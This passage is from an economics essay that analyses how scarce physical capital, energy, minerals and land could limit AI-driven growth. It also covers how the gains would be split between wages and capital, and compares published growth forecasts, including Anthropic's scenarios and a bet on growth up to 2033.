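Dysprosium is harder to replace. It keeps the strong magnets in compact electric motors working at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so to get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in material that few people want. Engineers could use ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, which is a serious drawback in a robot's arm. Motors need so little dysprosium that wasteful mining is probably affordable.

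### Oil and the switch to electricity

Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and roughly 1.5 trillion more are recoverable. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, about a third of past consumption, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital. An economy four times as large would need three more such stocks of capital. Building them the same way would use all the remaining 1.5 trillion barrels, leaving none for driving or heating.

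Natural gas would last longer because people have used only 16% of it. It would become a limit when the economy reached around eight to ten times its present size. Coal is practically unlimited at these scales, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. When a reader pointed out that chemical plants can turn coal and gas into oil, Binder agreed that substitutes are plentiful and said the limit applies only to today's production methods.

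Oil would become more expensive to extract long before it ran out. If oil and gas production needed five times as much capital, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year, and if it needed ten times as much, to 0.41. At some point it would be cheaper to run the economy on electricity. Binder models this by substituting electricity for all the fuel that industries burn. One unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Total electricity demand rises by 42%.

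The table gives the maximum growth rates at emergency use, with costs projected for 2030 and before any construction lags.

| Source of energy | Yearly growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
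| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Each row assumes a country gets all its grid power from one source, which no real country would do. Solar power without storage isn't practical as the only source because factories would stop every evening. Batteries solve that problem but take a lot of capital, and they account for the drop from 0.68 to 0.45.

A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder accepted this and added that batteries can be expensive. His figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of more storage. At its current rate, the economy would need about 1.5 years to produce as much capital as it already has with solar alone, and 2.2 years with four-hour batteries (1 divided by the growth rate). If every further four hours of storage added the same amount of time, twelve hours would raise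 this to 3.7 years. Growth would fall to 0.27 a year, and the economy would double every 2.6 years.

At 0.50 a year, nuclear power would be a better choice than building that much storage, but these rates assume that all capital is ready at once, and reactors take a long time to build. A mixture of solar, wind, some nuclear power and gas for windless nights would probably do better than any one of them. Batteries are also getting cheaper, and at the costs projected for 2035, the rate for solar with four-hour batteries is 0.49.

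The switch to electricity does make Binder's best-known results look optimistic. His estimate of 0.59 a year after lags allows for expensive energy and poorer ores by doubling the capital needs of mining and fuel production. That lowers the growth rate before lags only from 0.79 to 0.70. A grid run entirely on nuclear power would lower it to 0.50, and one run entirely on solar with four-hour batteries to 0.45. With the same lags, the formula used earlier then gives growth of about 0.40 to 0.44 a year, so the economy would double every 1.6 to 1.7 years instead of every 1.2.

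### Inputs that nobody can make

An automated economy can build more power stations and chip plants over time, but the supply of land is fixed. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh call inputs like land irreproducible and show that they can limit growth even when machines can do all human work.

How soon this matters depends on how easily other inputs can replace land. The CES ceiling formula also applies when land is the fixed input and everything else grows without limit. Trammell and Korinek put *a* for natural resources at 0.05 at most. At 0.05, output could rise to 20 times its present level if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, about 1,100 times if it is 0.7, and less than four times if it is 0.3.

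Growth would slow well before output reached the ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much of everything else would give only about seven times the output, and a hundred times as much would give about 17 times.

The estimates from studies of capital and labour don't cover land, so these figures only illustrate the range. The elasticity may be fairly high for industry, because a factory can have several floors or stand in a desert, and farms take up far more land than factories do. But solar panels and mines need a lot of room, and mines have to be where the ore is.

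In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reply that physical limits are too distant to prevent growth from accelerating. Energy is a good test of this. The Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use around 20 terawatts of energy. Solar panels covering 1% of the planet's surface, an area equal to about a thirtieth of its land, would supply roughly nine times present use if they converted a fifth of the light that reached them.

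Nuclear power would need much less land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If people used a hundred times as much energy as today and got it from reactors, the heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

Today's economy is far from these limits, but fast growth would reach them quickly. At 2% growth a year, energy use would take more than a century to increase ninefold, which is a little over three doublings. In an economy that doubled every 18 months, it would take about five years. Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore probably right that land and sunlight would not stop an industrial explosion from starting, but an explosion that depended on ever more energy could not continue on Earth for many decades.

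## Who earns more when physical capital is scarce?

If a car maker needs another press and nobody can deliver one for three years, the owners of existing presses can charge more for their use. Engineers earn little when their work is available for almost nothing, even if it is essential. A shortage of machines should therefore be visible in prices and incomes, possibly before it is visible in the growth figures.

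### How the split of income changes

An input's share of income in a competitive market matches how strongly output responds to it, so with the stock of machines fixed at today's level, the CES function gives

physical share = a / [a + (1 − a)·m^r] = a·(Y/Y₀)^((1 − σ)/σ)

Here *a* is the physical side's share today, m is the amount of thinking relative to today, and r is (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below 1, m^r shrinks towards zero as m grows, so the physical share rises towards 1. At σ = 0.5, the share rises in proportion to output. The table starts from a physical share of 40%.

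| σ | Physical share, 10 times the thinking | Physical share, 1,000 times | Earnings of today's machines, 10 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | over 99% | 3.7 times today's |
| 0.5 | 87% | over 99% | 4.7 times |
| 0.7 | 64% | 93% | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 4.0 times |
| 1.25 | 30% | 14% | 3.3 times |

Machines earn three to five times as much in every row. A high return on machines is therefore a sign that cognitive labour has become plentiful, but not that the two are complements. Machines' share of income is the better test, because it rises only if σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in cognitive labour cuts its total earnings by more than half and its price per unit by 95%.

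If manual labour stays scarce, its wages count towards the physical share, which then starts at about 60%.

### Owners of machines and owners of AI

Growiec and colleagues use the same kind of function to work out who receives the gains. As long as some essential tasks need people, capital's share of income settles below 1 and human workers receive the rest. Once AI can do every essential task, capital's share tends to 1, while the shares of human work and AI software tend to zero. Software earns little in the end because it never stays the scarce input for long.

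That last result holds only if AI companies compete with each other. A single seller could charge a factory almost everything the factory gained from using AI, and the paper describes the AI market as prone to natural monopoly. AI companies might then keep a large share of income for much longer than the formula implies.

"Capital" includes chips and robots as well as presses, and their owners may earn different returns. Korinek and Suh consider a case in which AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks but hardly any compute exists to run it. At first, a unit of compute earns as much as the worker it could replace. As investors build more compute, its return falls to that of ordinary capital. Owners of the scarcest kind of capital earn the most, but only until enough of it is built. If chips became plentiful while power stations stayed scarce, the extra income would move from chip owners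 to power companies.

Far fewer people live off capital than off wages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. As wages become a smaller share of income, they expect income inequality to approach inequality in ownership. If foreigners own most of a country's machines, much of the gain would go abroad.

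### Wages if people keep the physical jobs

Wages can rise even if the capital share gets close to 1. If output triples while labour's share halves, average pay rises by 50%.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, workers who lose intelligence tasks to AI move into physical jobs, which machines cannot take over. More intelligence raises pay by making each physical worker more valuable, but the influx of workers lowers it because more people share the same machines. In the baseline, wages rise whenever automation increases output by a larger percentage than it increases the share of workers in physical jobs.

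Under the paper's equations, with AI capital and machines both fixed, wages rise by about a third as AI's share of intelligence tasks grows to around 30%, then fall to 20% below that peak at full automation. Much of the rise may already have happened. From the paper's suggested starting point, with 14% of these tasks automated, wages rise by less than 2% before falling to 18% below their starting level, even though output nearly doubles.

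This rise and fall in wages depends on the weights Kording and Marinescu chose for their illustration. With a somewhat larger weight on the physical sector, wages rise all the way to full automation.

Wages also keep rising if AI capital grows fast enough. When it doubles every six months, they rise throughout a five-year automation period and then level off. By the same equations, their final level is more than five times the wage at 14% automation, because every meal or building still requires physical work by people, and unlimited cognitive labour makes that work much more productive. If AI capital doubles only every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. They fall for a time if AI capital grows slowly and the elasticity between the two sectors is 1.33, because virtual products then compete with the work that people have moved into.

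In the model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises. Estimates by Hampole and colleagues, which Kording and Marinescu cite, imply that the share in jobs such as food preparation was falling, because firms that didn't use AI were growing more slowly. By that test, automation should still have been raising average wages in 2025. But some workers can lose a lot even when the average rises. The model assumes that everyone earns the same wage and can change jobs freely, whereas an accountant who has to become a roofer may never earn as much again.

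### Wages if machines can do every job

Korinek and Suh allow machines to take over physical jobs too. In their model, production combines many tasks of differing complexity. People can do all of them, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. In a task that machines can do, one unit of capital does the work of one person. People earn more than a unit of capital as long as

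K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K/L is capital per worker and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. While this holds, people concentrate on the tasks only they can do, and they are scarce there. If Φ rises too far, there are more workers than those tasks need. Some have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

The simulations begin with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61% of tasks automated, so the tipping point comes when 82% of tasks are automated. If no more machines are built, the formulas imply that output rises by 31% between those two levels of automation, while wages start falling immediately and end up 64% lower. Extra machines would help workers by making machines plentiful again and people scarce.

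Wages therefore depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation. Suppose the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a constant percentage each year. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, including an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. These assumptions give the following results.

| Yearly fall in the share of human-only tasks | Long-run wage growth |
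|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| Above 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9%, because it puts abundant machines to use. Above that rate, it is increasingly bad for wages, and they collapse if the tasks only humans can do disappear faster than capital grows.

The 18% is a high estimate, because this model has no construction lags and assumes that each unit of capital produces half its value in a year, compared with about a third today. If builders could expand the capital stock by only 5% a year, wages would collapse at any rate of automation above 5%. Slow construction therefore makes a fall in wages more likely, even though it also makes fast growth less likely.

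No amount of saving protects wages if machines can eventually do every task. If full automation takes 20 years, wages in the simulation rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three, and from then on the economy grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones, and wages start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

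The depth of these collapses is not informative, because it comes from treating one unit of capital as equal to one worker. In practice, wages would fall towards the cost of a machine that could do the job. This floor on wages could rise if automated research kept making each machine more productive, an effect Korinek and Suh find in an extension of their model. Scarce minerals or land would lower wages.

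The two models could well describe successive periods. While robots remain scarce, probably well into the 2030s, people who can do physical work should gain from abundant cognitive labour, and office workers who can't switch should lose. Growiec and colleagues also expect a shortage of AI-operated machines might benefit manual workers for a while. Once robots are plentiful, Korinek and Suh's result is more relevant.

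### Earlier tests for an approaching acceleration

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this kind in economic data well before the current boom. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper later published in a journal (Nordhaus, 2021), he asked whether computing was about to make growth accelerate sharply. Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, in which labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25.

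In this model, capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates because a 10% improvement in capital adds about 3% to output when capital's share is 30%, but 6% when the share is 60%. Nordhaus derived six predictions about whether measurable quantities would be positive or negative, and the best estimates had the opposite sign for four of them.

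That was good evidence against an acceleration already under way, but it has little bearing on AI that did not yet exist. The model also reaches a high capital share by a different route. Capital's share rises with an elasticity above 1 because capital becomes abundant and replaces workers, whereas with an elasticity below 1 it rises because capital is scarce. Earnings per machine can distinguish the two cases, because each effective unit of capital earns less when capital is abundant and more when it is scarce.

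### Signs of scarcity in 2026

American workers now receive an unusually small share of income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half (Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026)). Corporate profits reached a record share (International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026)). By a separate measure, which covers businesses outside farming, labour's share was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026)).

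Scarce machines can't explain most of this decline, because it happened before AI supplied much cognitive labour. Labour's share was between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, points to workers' weaker bargaining position over the past five years. Older kinds of automation and dominant firms with high profit margins could also have reduced labour's share.

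The return on capital should be a more direct sign of scarcity, but profits are an imperfect guide to it. Profit per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Scarce equipment would raise that figure, but so would market power, lower taxes or slow wage growth. The figure also measures profit relative to output, whereas the return on capital is total profit divided by the value of the machines and buildings used to earn it.

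There is little sign of a general shortage of physical capital in US manufacturing. Abundant cognitive labour should first raise output from existing machines, but factories produced only 0.8% more than a year earlier, and output per hour fell by 0.1%. Hourly pay in manufacturing rose by 5.2%, compared with 4.2% across all non-farm businesses, as one would expect if physical work were becoming more valuable. However, a gap of one percentage point in a single year could easily have some other cause.

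Real interest rates (rates after inflation) reflect what lenders expect. Under the savings rule for patient households, with a discount rate of 2% and an η of 2, people who expected their consumption to grow by 12% a year would want a real return of 26% to lend. No rich country's government pays anything close to that, so lenders evidently don't expect such growth soon, though they could be wrong. A smaller rise in rates would be hard to interpret, because government borrowing, central banks and the savings of ageing populations also affect them.

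A shortage of physical capital should also make machinery more expensive relative to other goods. Tariffs and expensive steel have the same effect, while AI that improved the design of machines would hide it by lowering their prices. Prices can also understate a shortage when manufacturers let waiting times grow instead of charging more, so the five-year wait for gas turbines is clearer evidence of scarcity than their price. Electricity prices respond to data centres, but also to the cost of gas, the weather and the regulators who set household rates. If expensive electricity and long waits for equipment spread from data centres to ordinary factories and building sites, that would be much stronger evidence of a shortage across the economy.

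### Building more and sharing more

Kording and Marinescu recommend subsidies for physical investment, for example in construction and hospitality. In their model, doubling the stock of machines raises wages at full automation by about a third. They consider a subsidy easier to target than a tax on AI, because replacing workers with AI lowers wages while using more AI raises them. The argument holds only for equipment that needs people, such as a crane, where a subsidy raises the operator's pay. Subsidised robots may replace workers instead.

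They also suggest slowing automation to give investment time to catch up, along with wage insurance, which tops up the income of displaced workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wants the fastest wage growth starts to hold automation back after 14 years. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up nearly all the output it could have had.

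Growiec and colleagues favour sharing the income from capital in an economy where AI does everything. One way is to tax capital income and pay everyone a basic income that grows with it. Another is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake they cannot sell. A tax on the use of AI models would work for a while, but its revenue would shrink relative to the economy as AI's own share of income fell.

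Taxing scarce physical capital discourages people from building more of it. In the AK economy with σ = 0.5, capital earns 78% a year and patient households save enough for growth of 38%. If the government took half of that return and gave it to people to spend, the same savings rule would give growth of about 18%. Redistributing existing shares once would not reduce the return on new investment, but taking a share of every new company would discourage investors much as a tax does. Taxing capital and redistributing shares both work better if countries coordinate, because owners can move their capital abroad.

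## Why do growth forecasts differ so widely?

Forecasts of annual growth in rich economies with advanced AI range from little more than the usual 2% to 100%. Moll and Imas, whose own baseline is 4% to 5% for the next 10 to 15 years, collect some of the higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15%. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* suggests that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take that to mean 100% a year, although two doublings in a decade would need only 15% a year.

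Anthropic's economists present three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The table lists these scenarios alongside the other forecasts and Binder's estimates for an automated economy.

| Forecast | Date | Yearly growth | Period | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | September 2026 | 2.4% | Year to January 2030 | People |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | September 2026 | 4–5% | Next 10 to 15 years | Mostly people |
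| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | September 2026 | 5.4% | Year to January 2030 | People |
| Amodei | February 2026 | 10–15% | – | – |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | September 2026 | 15.4% | Year to January 2030 | People |
| Binder | 2026 | 15–19% for the first doubling, later about 35–80% | After full automation | Robots |

The forecasts at the top and bottom of the table can both be right. If full automation arrived in 2045, the economy could grow by 4% or 5% a year until then and double every year or two afterwards. Moll and Imas say explicitly that their argument is not about 2080 or 2100.

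### How much of the gap is about machines?

Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate from the answer. For example, growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This approach also helps separate disagreements about machines from other disagreements.

Growth of 4.5% a year would raise output to 1.9 times today's level in 15 years. Ordinary growth of 2% would raise it to 1.35 times, so AI would make output about 44% higher than it would otherwise be. By the earlier CES estimates, ten times as much cognitive labour would let today's machines produce 1.6 to 3.0 times as much. A shortage of machines is therefore not enough to explain a baseline forecast of 4% to 5%. Anyone who makes that forecast must also expect AI to increase cognitive labour much less than tenfold,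 firms to be slow to use AI, or customers to want little of what it makes cheap.

Growth of 12% a year, in the middle of Amodei's range, would raise output to 1.6 times today's level in about four years and to 3.0 times in under ten. Existing machines might support that growth for that long, but further growth would require new ones. An economy that doubled every year would pass the same two levels after eight and 19 months. Physical capital becomes the main issue almost immediately only at that faster rate, and the forecast then depends on robots, reinvestment and construction lags.

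### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues estimate how much AI raises productivity by multiplying four numbers:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of workers' tasks AI can do × how much of that work firms give it × saving on each piece of work

In the substantial scenario for 2030, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a logarithm and means that the work costs 36% less.) The modest scenario gives 0.7% and the extreme one 14%. This twentyfold range comes entirely from assumptions about AI and its adoption.

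The 2024 forecasts by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also differ because they use different inputs in the same formula, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. The formula doesn't include physical capital. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Aghion and Bunel expected 0.7, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*.

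Work that AI takes over needs capital, so the output that Korinek and colleagues derive from the productivity gain depends on how much capital is supplied. They assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. With that assumption, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher in the extreme scenario than it would have been without AI. If the stock responds only a third as strongly, the gain is 21%, and if investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, it is 43%. The gain in the modest scenario is 1.6%, so assumptions about AI seem to matter far more than assumptions about capital.

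That test understates the importance of capital, because every version of the extreme scenario assumes very heavy investment. In the main version, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI, which requires it to grow by about 14% a year from the middle of 2026. With the paper's capital-output ratio of 3.5 and depreciation of 5%, this means investing about two thirds of GDP, compared with a quarter in its economy without AI. Even the 21% version requires investing about half of GDP.

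Korinek and colleagues accept that they assume more capital than five years of saving at past rates would supply. They defend this by arguing that most of it would be compute, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. That is reasonable for data centres but less so for the power stations that supply them, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two because it treats all capital as one good.

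If the United States invested 40% of its output, as China has, and borrowed nothing abroad, the paper's equations would give a GDP gain of roughly 12% instead of 32%. With no extra capital, the gain would be about 5% even if everyone had a job, because AI could take over new tasks only by drawing capital away from old ones. The 15.4% growth rate therefore partly reflects a predicted investment boom that has no precedent.

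The model would predict faster growth if it included capable robots or a larger effect of AI on research. In the model, AI's effect on research increases the stock of ideas in 2030 by only 0.6%. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound.

Epoch AI's *GATE* model puts more weight on investment in compute and has a similar elasticity between tasks, about 0.6. In its default simulation, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the tasks that workers used to do and growth is 15.4%. The two models define tasks differently, but their growth forecasts for a given amount of automation are much closer than their headline forecasts.

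### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires several assumptions to hold at once. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on what it automates. Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much economic value, and automated research has to make technology improve explosively.

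Scarce physical inputs are mentioned explicitly only under the assumption about spending. If every house still needs copper, land or cranes that are in short supply, cheap cognitive labour leads people to spend a larger share of their money on those inputs, and the shortage holds back growth. The assumption also fails if some jobs are too messy to automate or if customers want a human to do them.

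The assumption of fast automation also depends partly on physical capital, since replacing manual workers takes hundreds of millions of robots. Research depends partly on it too, because prototypes and experiments need equipment. The assumptions about buyers and cyber incidents have little to do with a shortage of machines.

Demand has received more attention lately. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output. The consumer market would shrink relative to the economy, and AI innovators might then earn too little to continue. This would be a problem for the fastest forecasts, because they depend on that shift from consumption to investment. As before, the objection is weaker if governments do the buying.

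Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that once a technology has become cheap, further growth comes from needs it has not yet met. Electricity generation is only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, although the economy could not do without either. But her argument does not determine how fast the economy will grow, since it kept growing as electricity and printing got cheaper, and AI might also help meet the next needs.

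The list of five is also stricter than necessary. The AK economy can grow by 12% a year with no improvement in technology, so explosive research isn't necessary if machines can do all the work and owners keep investing. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research might not transform growth on its own. The other requirements are harder to do without, and a long delay in any of them could easily keep growth in single digits until 2040.

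### Weak links

The most detailed case for slow growth comes from Jones and Tonetti, whose model divides production into many tasks that either people or machines can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so each task is a "weak link", and doing one perfectly achieves little if the others stay slow. Machines improve at their tasks much faster than people do at theirs. When a machine becomes cheaper than a person for a task, it takes over, and that task starts improving at the faster rate.

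They use this model to explain past growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour don't account for. In American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had improved just as much but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that improving them further would hardly have mattered.

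The 87% figure is rough. Jones and Tonetti had no historical record of which tasks were automated when, so they asked ChatGPT to compile one, which they call a "heroic measurement". With an elasticity of 0.1, the lost share falls to 57%, and with 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning productivity would have declined. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

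Jones and Tonetti's projections add a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In an earlier version of the paper, from January, the income figure was 19%. In a second projection, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task.

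In the slow projection, human labour limits growth because AI cannot yet do some tasks. Physical capital is plentiful, since the economy invests a constant 20% of its output and new machines work as soon as someone pays for them. The fast projection's weakness is that it requires presses, cranes and power stations to improve like computers, which heavy equipment has never come close to doing.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that nothing in this model is specific to AI. A single stock of ideas improves every task, whereas real firms would direct research at whatever was holding them up. The model also has no way for AI to improve itself, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI, and doubts that relationships measured over the past 40 years still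 hold after the last few years of progress.

Digital workers alone would raise output by a limited amount. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited productivity in all cognitive tasks, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by 50% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by just under 20% if it is 0.3. Spread over a decade, a 50% gain would add about four percentage points to annual growth, with no further boost afterwards. Larger gains would require machines that do physical work.

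Directed research is the stronger objection, because researchers could concentrate on exactly those machines. Firms had the same incentive in past decades, so the historical figures already reflect some directed research, but firms never had millions of AI researchers to assign to the problem. Neither Coey nor Jones and Tonetti can estimate from past data how much those researchers could speed up robotics.

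### Is slow growth a forecast of incomplete automation?

Binder argues that slow-growth forecasters implicitly deny full automation, and this is true of most of these forecasts. Korinek and colleagues leave out robots, which is largely why their forecast stops at 2030. In Jones and Tonetti's slow projection, people still do some of the work long after 2075. Moll and Imas put the lack of fast, economy-wide automation first on their list. None of them hides this, so Binder's charge correctly describes their forecasts more than it counts against them. But it does mean that these growth rates aren't evidence of what would happen once robots can do everything.

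Saving is the main exception. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives those two growth rates depending on how saving responds. In the AK economy with an elasticity of 0.5, they would correspond to saving 20% and 9% of output. An economy could therefore automate everything and still grow slowly if the owners of its capital preferred consuming to saving.

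This also supports the comment on Moorhouse's interview that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible, not that it is likely. To turn the maximum rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into a forecast, Binder would need a date for the arrival of capable robots, a savings rate, and some estimate of how governments and voters would react to factories spreading that fast.

### Growth in 2026

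US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. That rate is already within the range Moll and Imas give for the next decade or more. It is also close to the 4.7% of 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom according to Korinek and colleagues.

A single quarter is weak evidence, though. The annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace, about 1.1% over three months, continued for a year. The upward revision also partly reflected business investment driven by AI data centre construction, which raises GDP whether or not AI has made anyone more productive.

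GDP includes spending on a building or machine as it is built, before it produces anything. Suppose an economy has a GDP of 100 and spends 2 of it on data centres. If it spends 3 the next year and nothing else changes, GDP grows by 1%, even if none of the data centres is finished. If spending stays at 3 in the third year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls back to 2, it subtracts about a percentage point. Once spending is back at 2, the boom adds to GDP only through what the finished data centres help to produce.

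Spending on data centres adds less to GDP when some of the equipment is imported. When an American company buys chips made in Taiwan, statisticians count them as investment but subtract the same amount as imports. If the extra spending equalled 1% of GDP and half of it went on foreign chips, GDP would rise by 0.5%. It would rise by even less if builders and electricians left other projects to work on the data centres.

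Anthropic's scenarios leave out this effect. *What will our economic future look like?* reports that several economists who reviewed the scenarios asked the company to make clearer that the model ignores demand from data-centre construction. Growth could therefore exceed the scenarios' projections for a few years even if AI is no more useful than they assume. Higher output from existing equipment would be better evidence of AI's own contribution, but American factories have shown little sign of that so far.

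### A bet on 2033

Moll has bet money on the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which five people agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

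The fast-growth side has staked $60,000 in total against $240,000, so it profits on average if the chance of such a year is above 20%. Some informed people on each side of that figure are therefore willing to risk money on their view, but the bet doesn't show how far their estimates are from 20%.

The bet also tests less than it seems to. If output per person grew by 12% every year from 2027 to 2033, it would more than double, and Moll would win even though his baseline had been far too low. Anthropic's extreme scenario would just pass the threshold at the start of 2030. A construction boom could also pass it, since unfinished factories count towards GDP.

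New robot factories are unlikely to produce the growth that the faster forecasts predict, because robots will probably still be scarce in 2033. More plausibly, that growth could come from getting more out of existing machines. If firms used AI to raise those machines' output by 60% within three years, the low end of the earlier range, growth would average 17% a year without additional machines.
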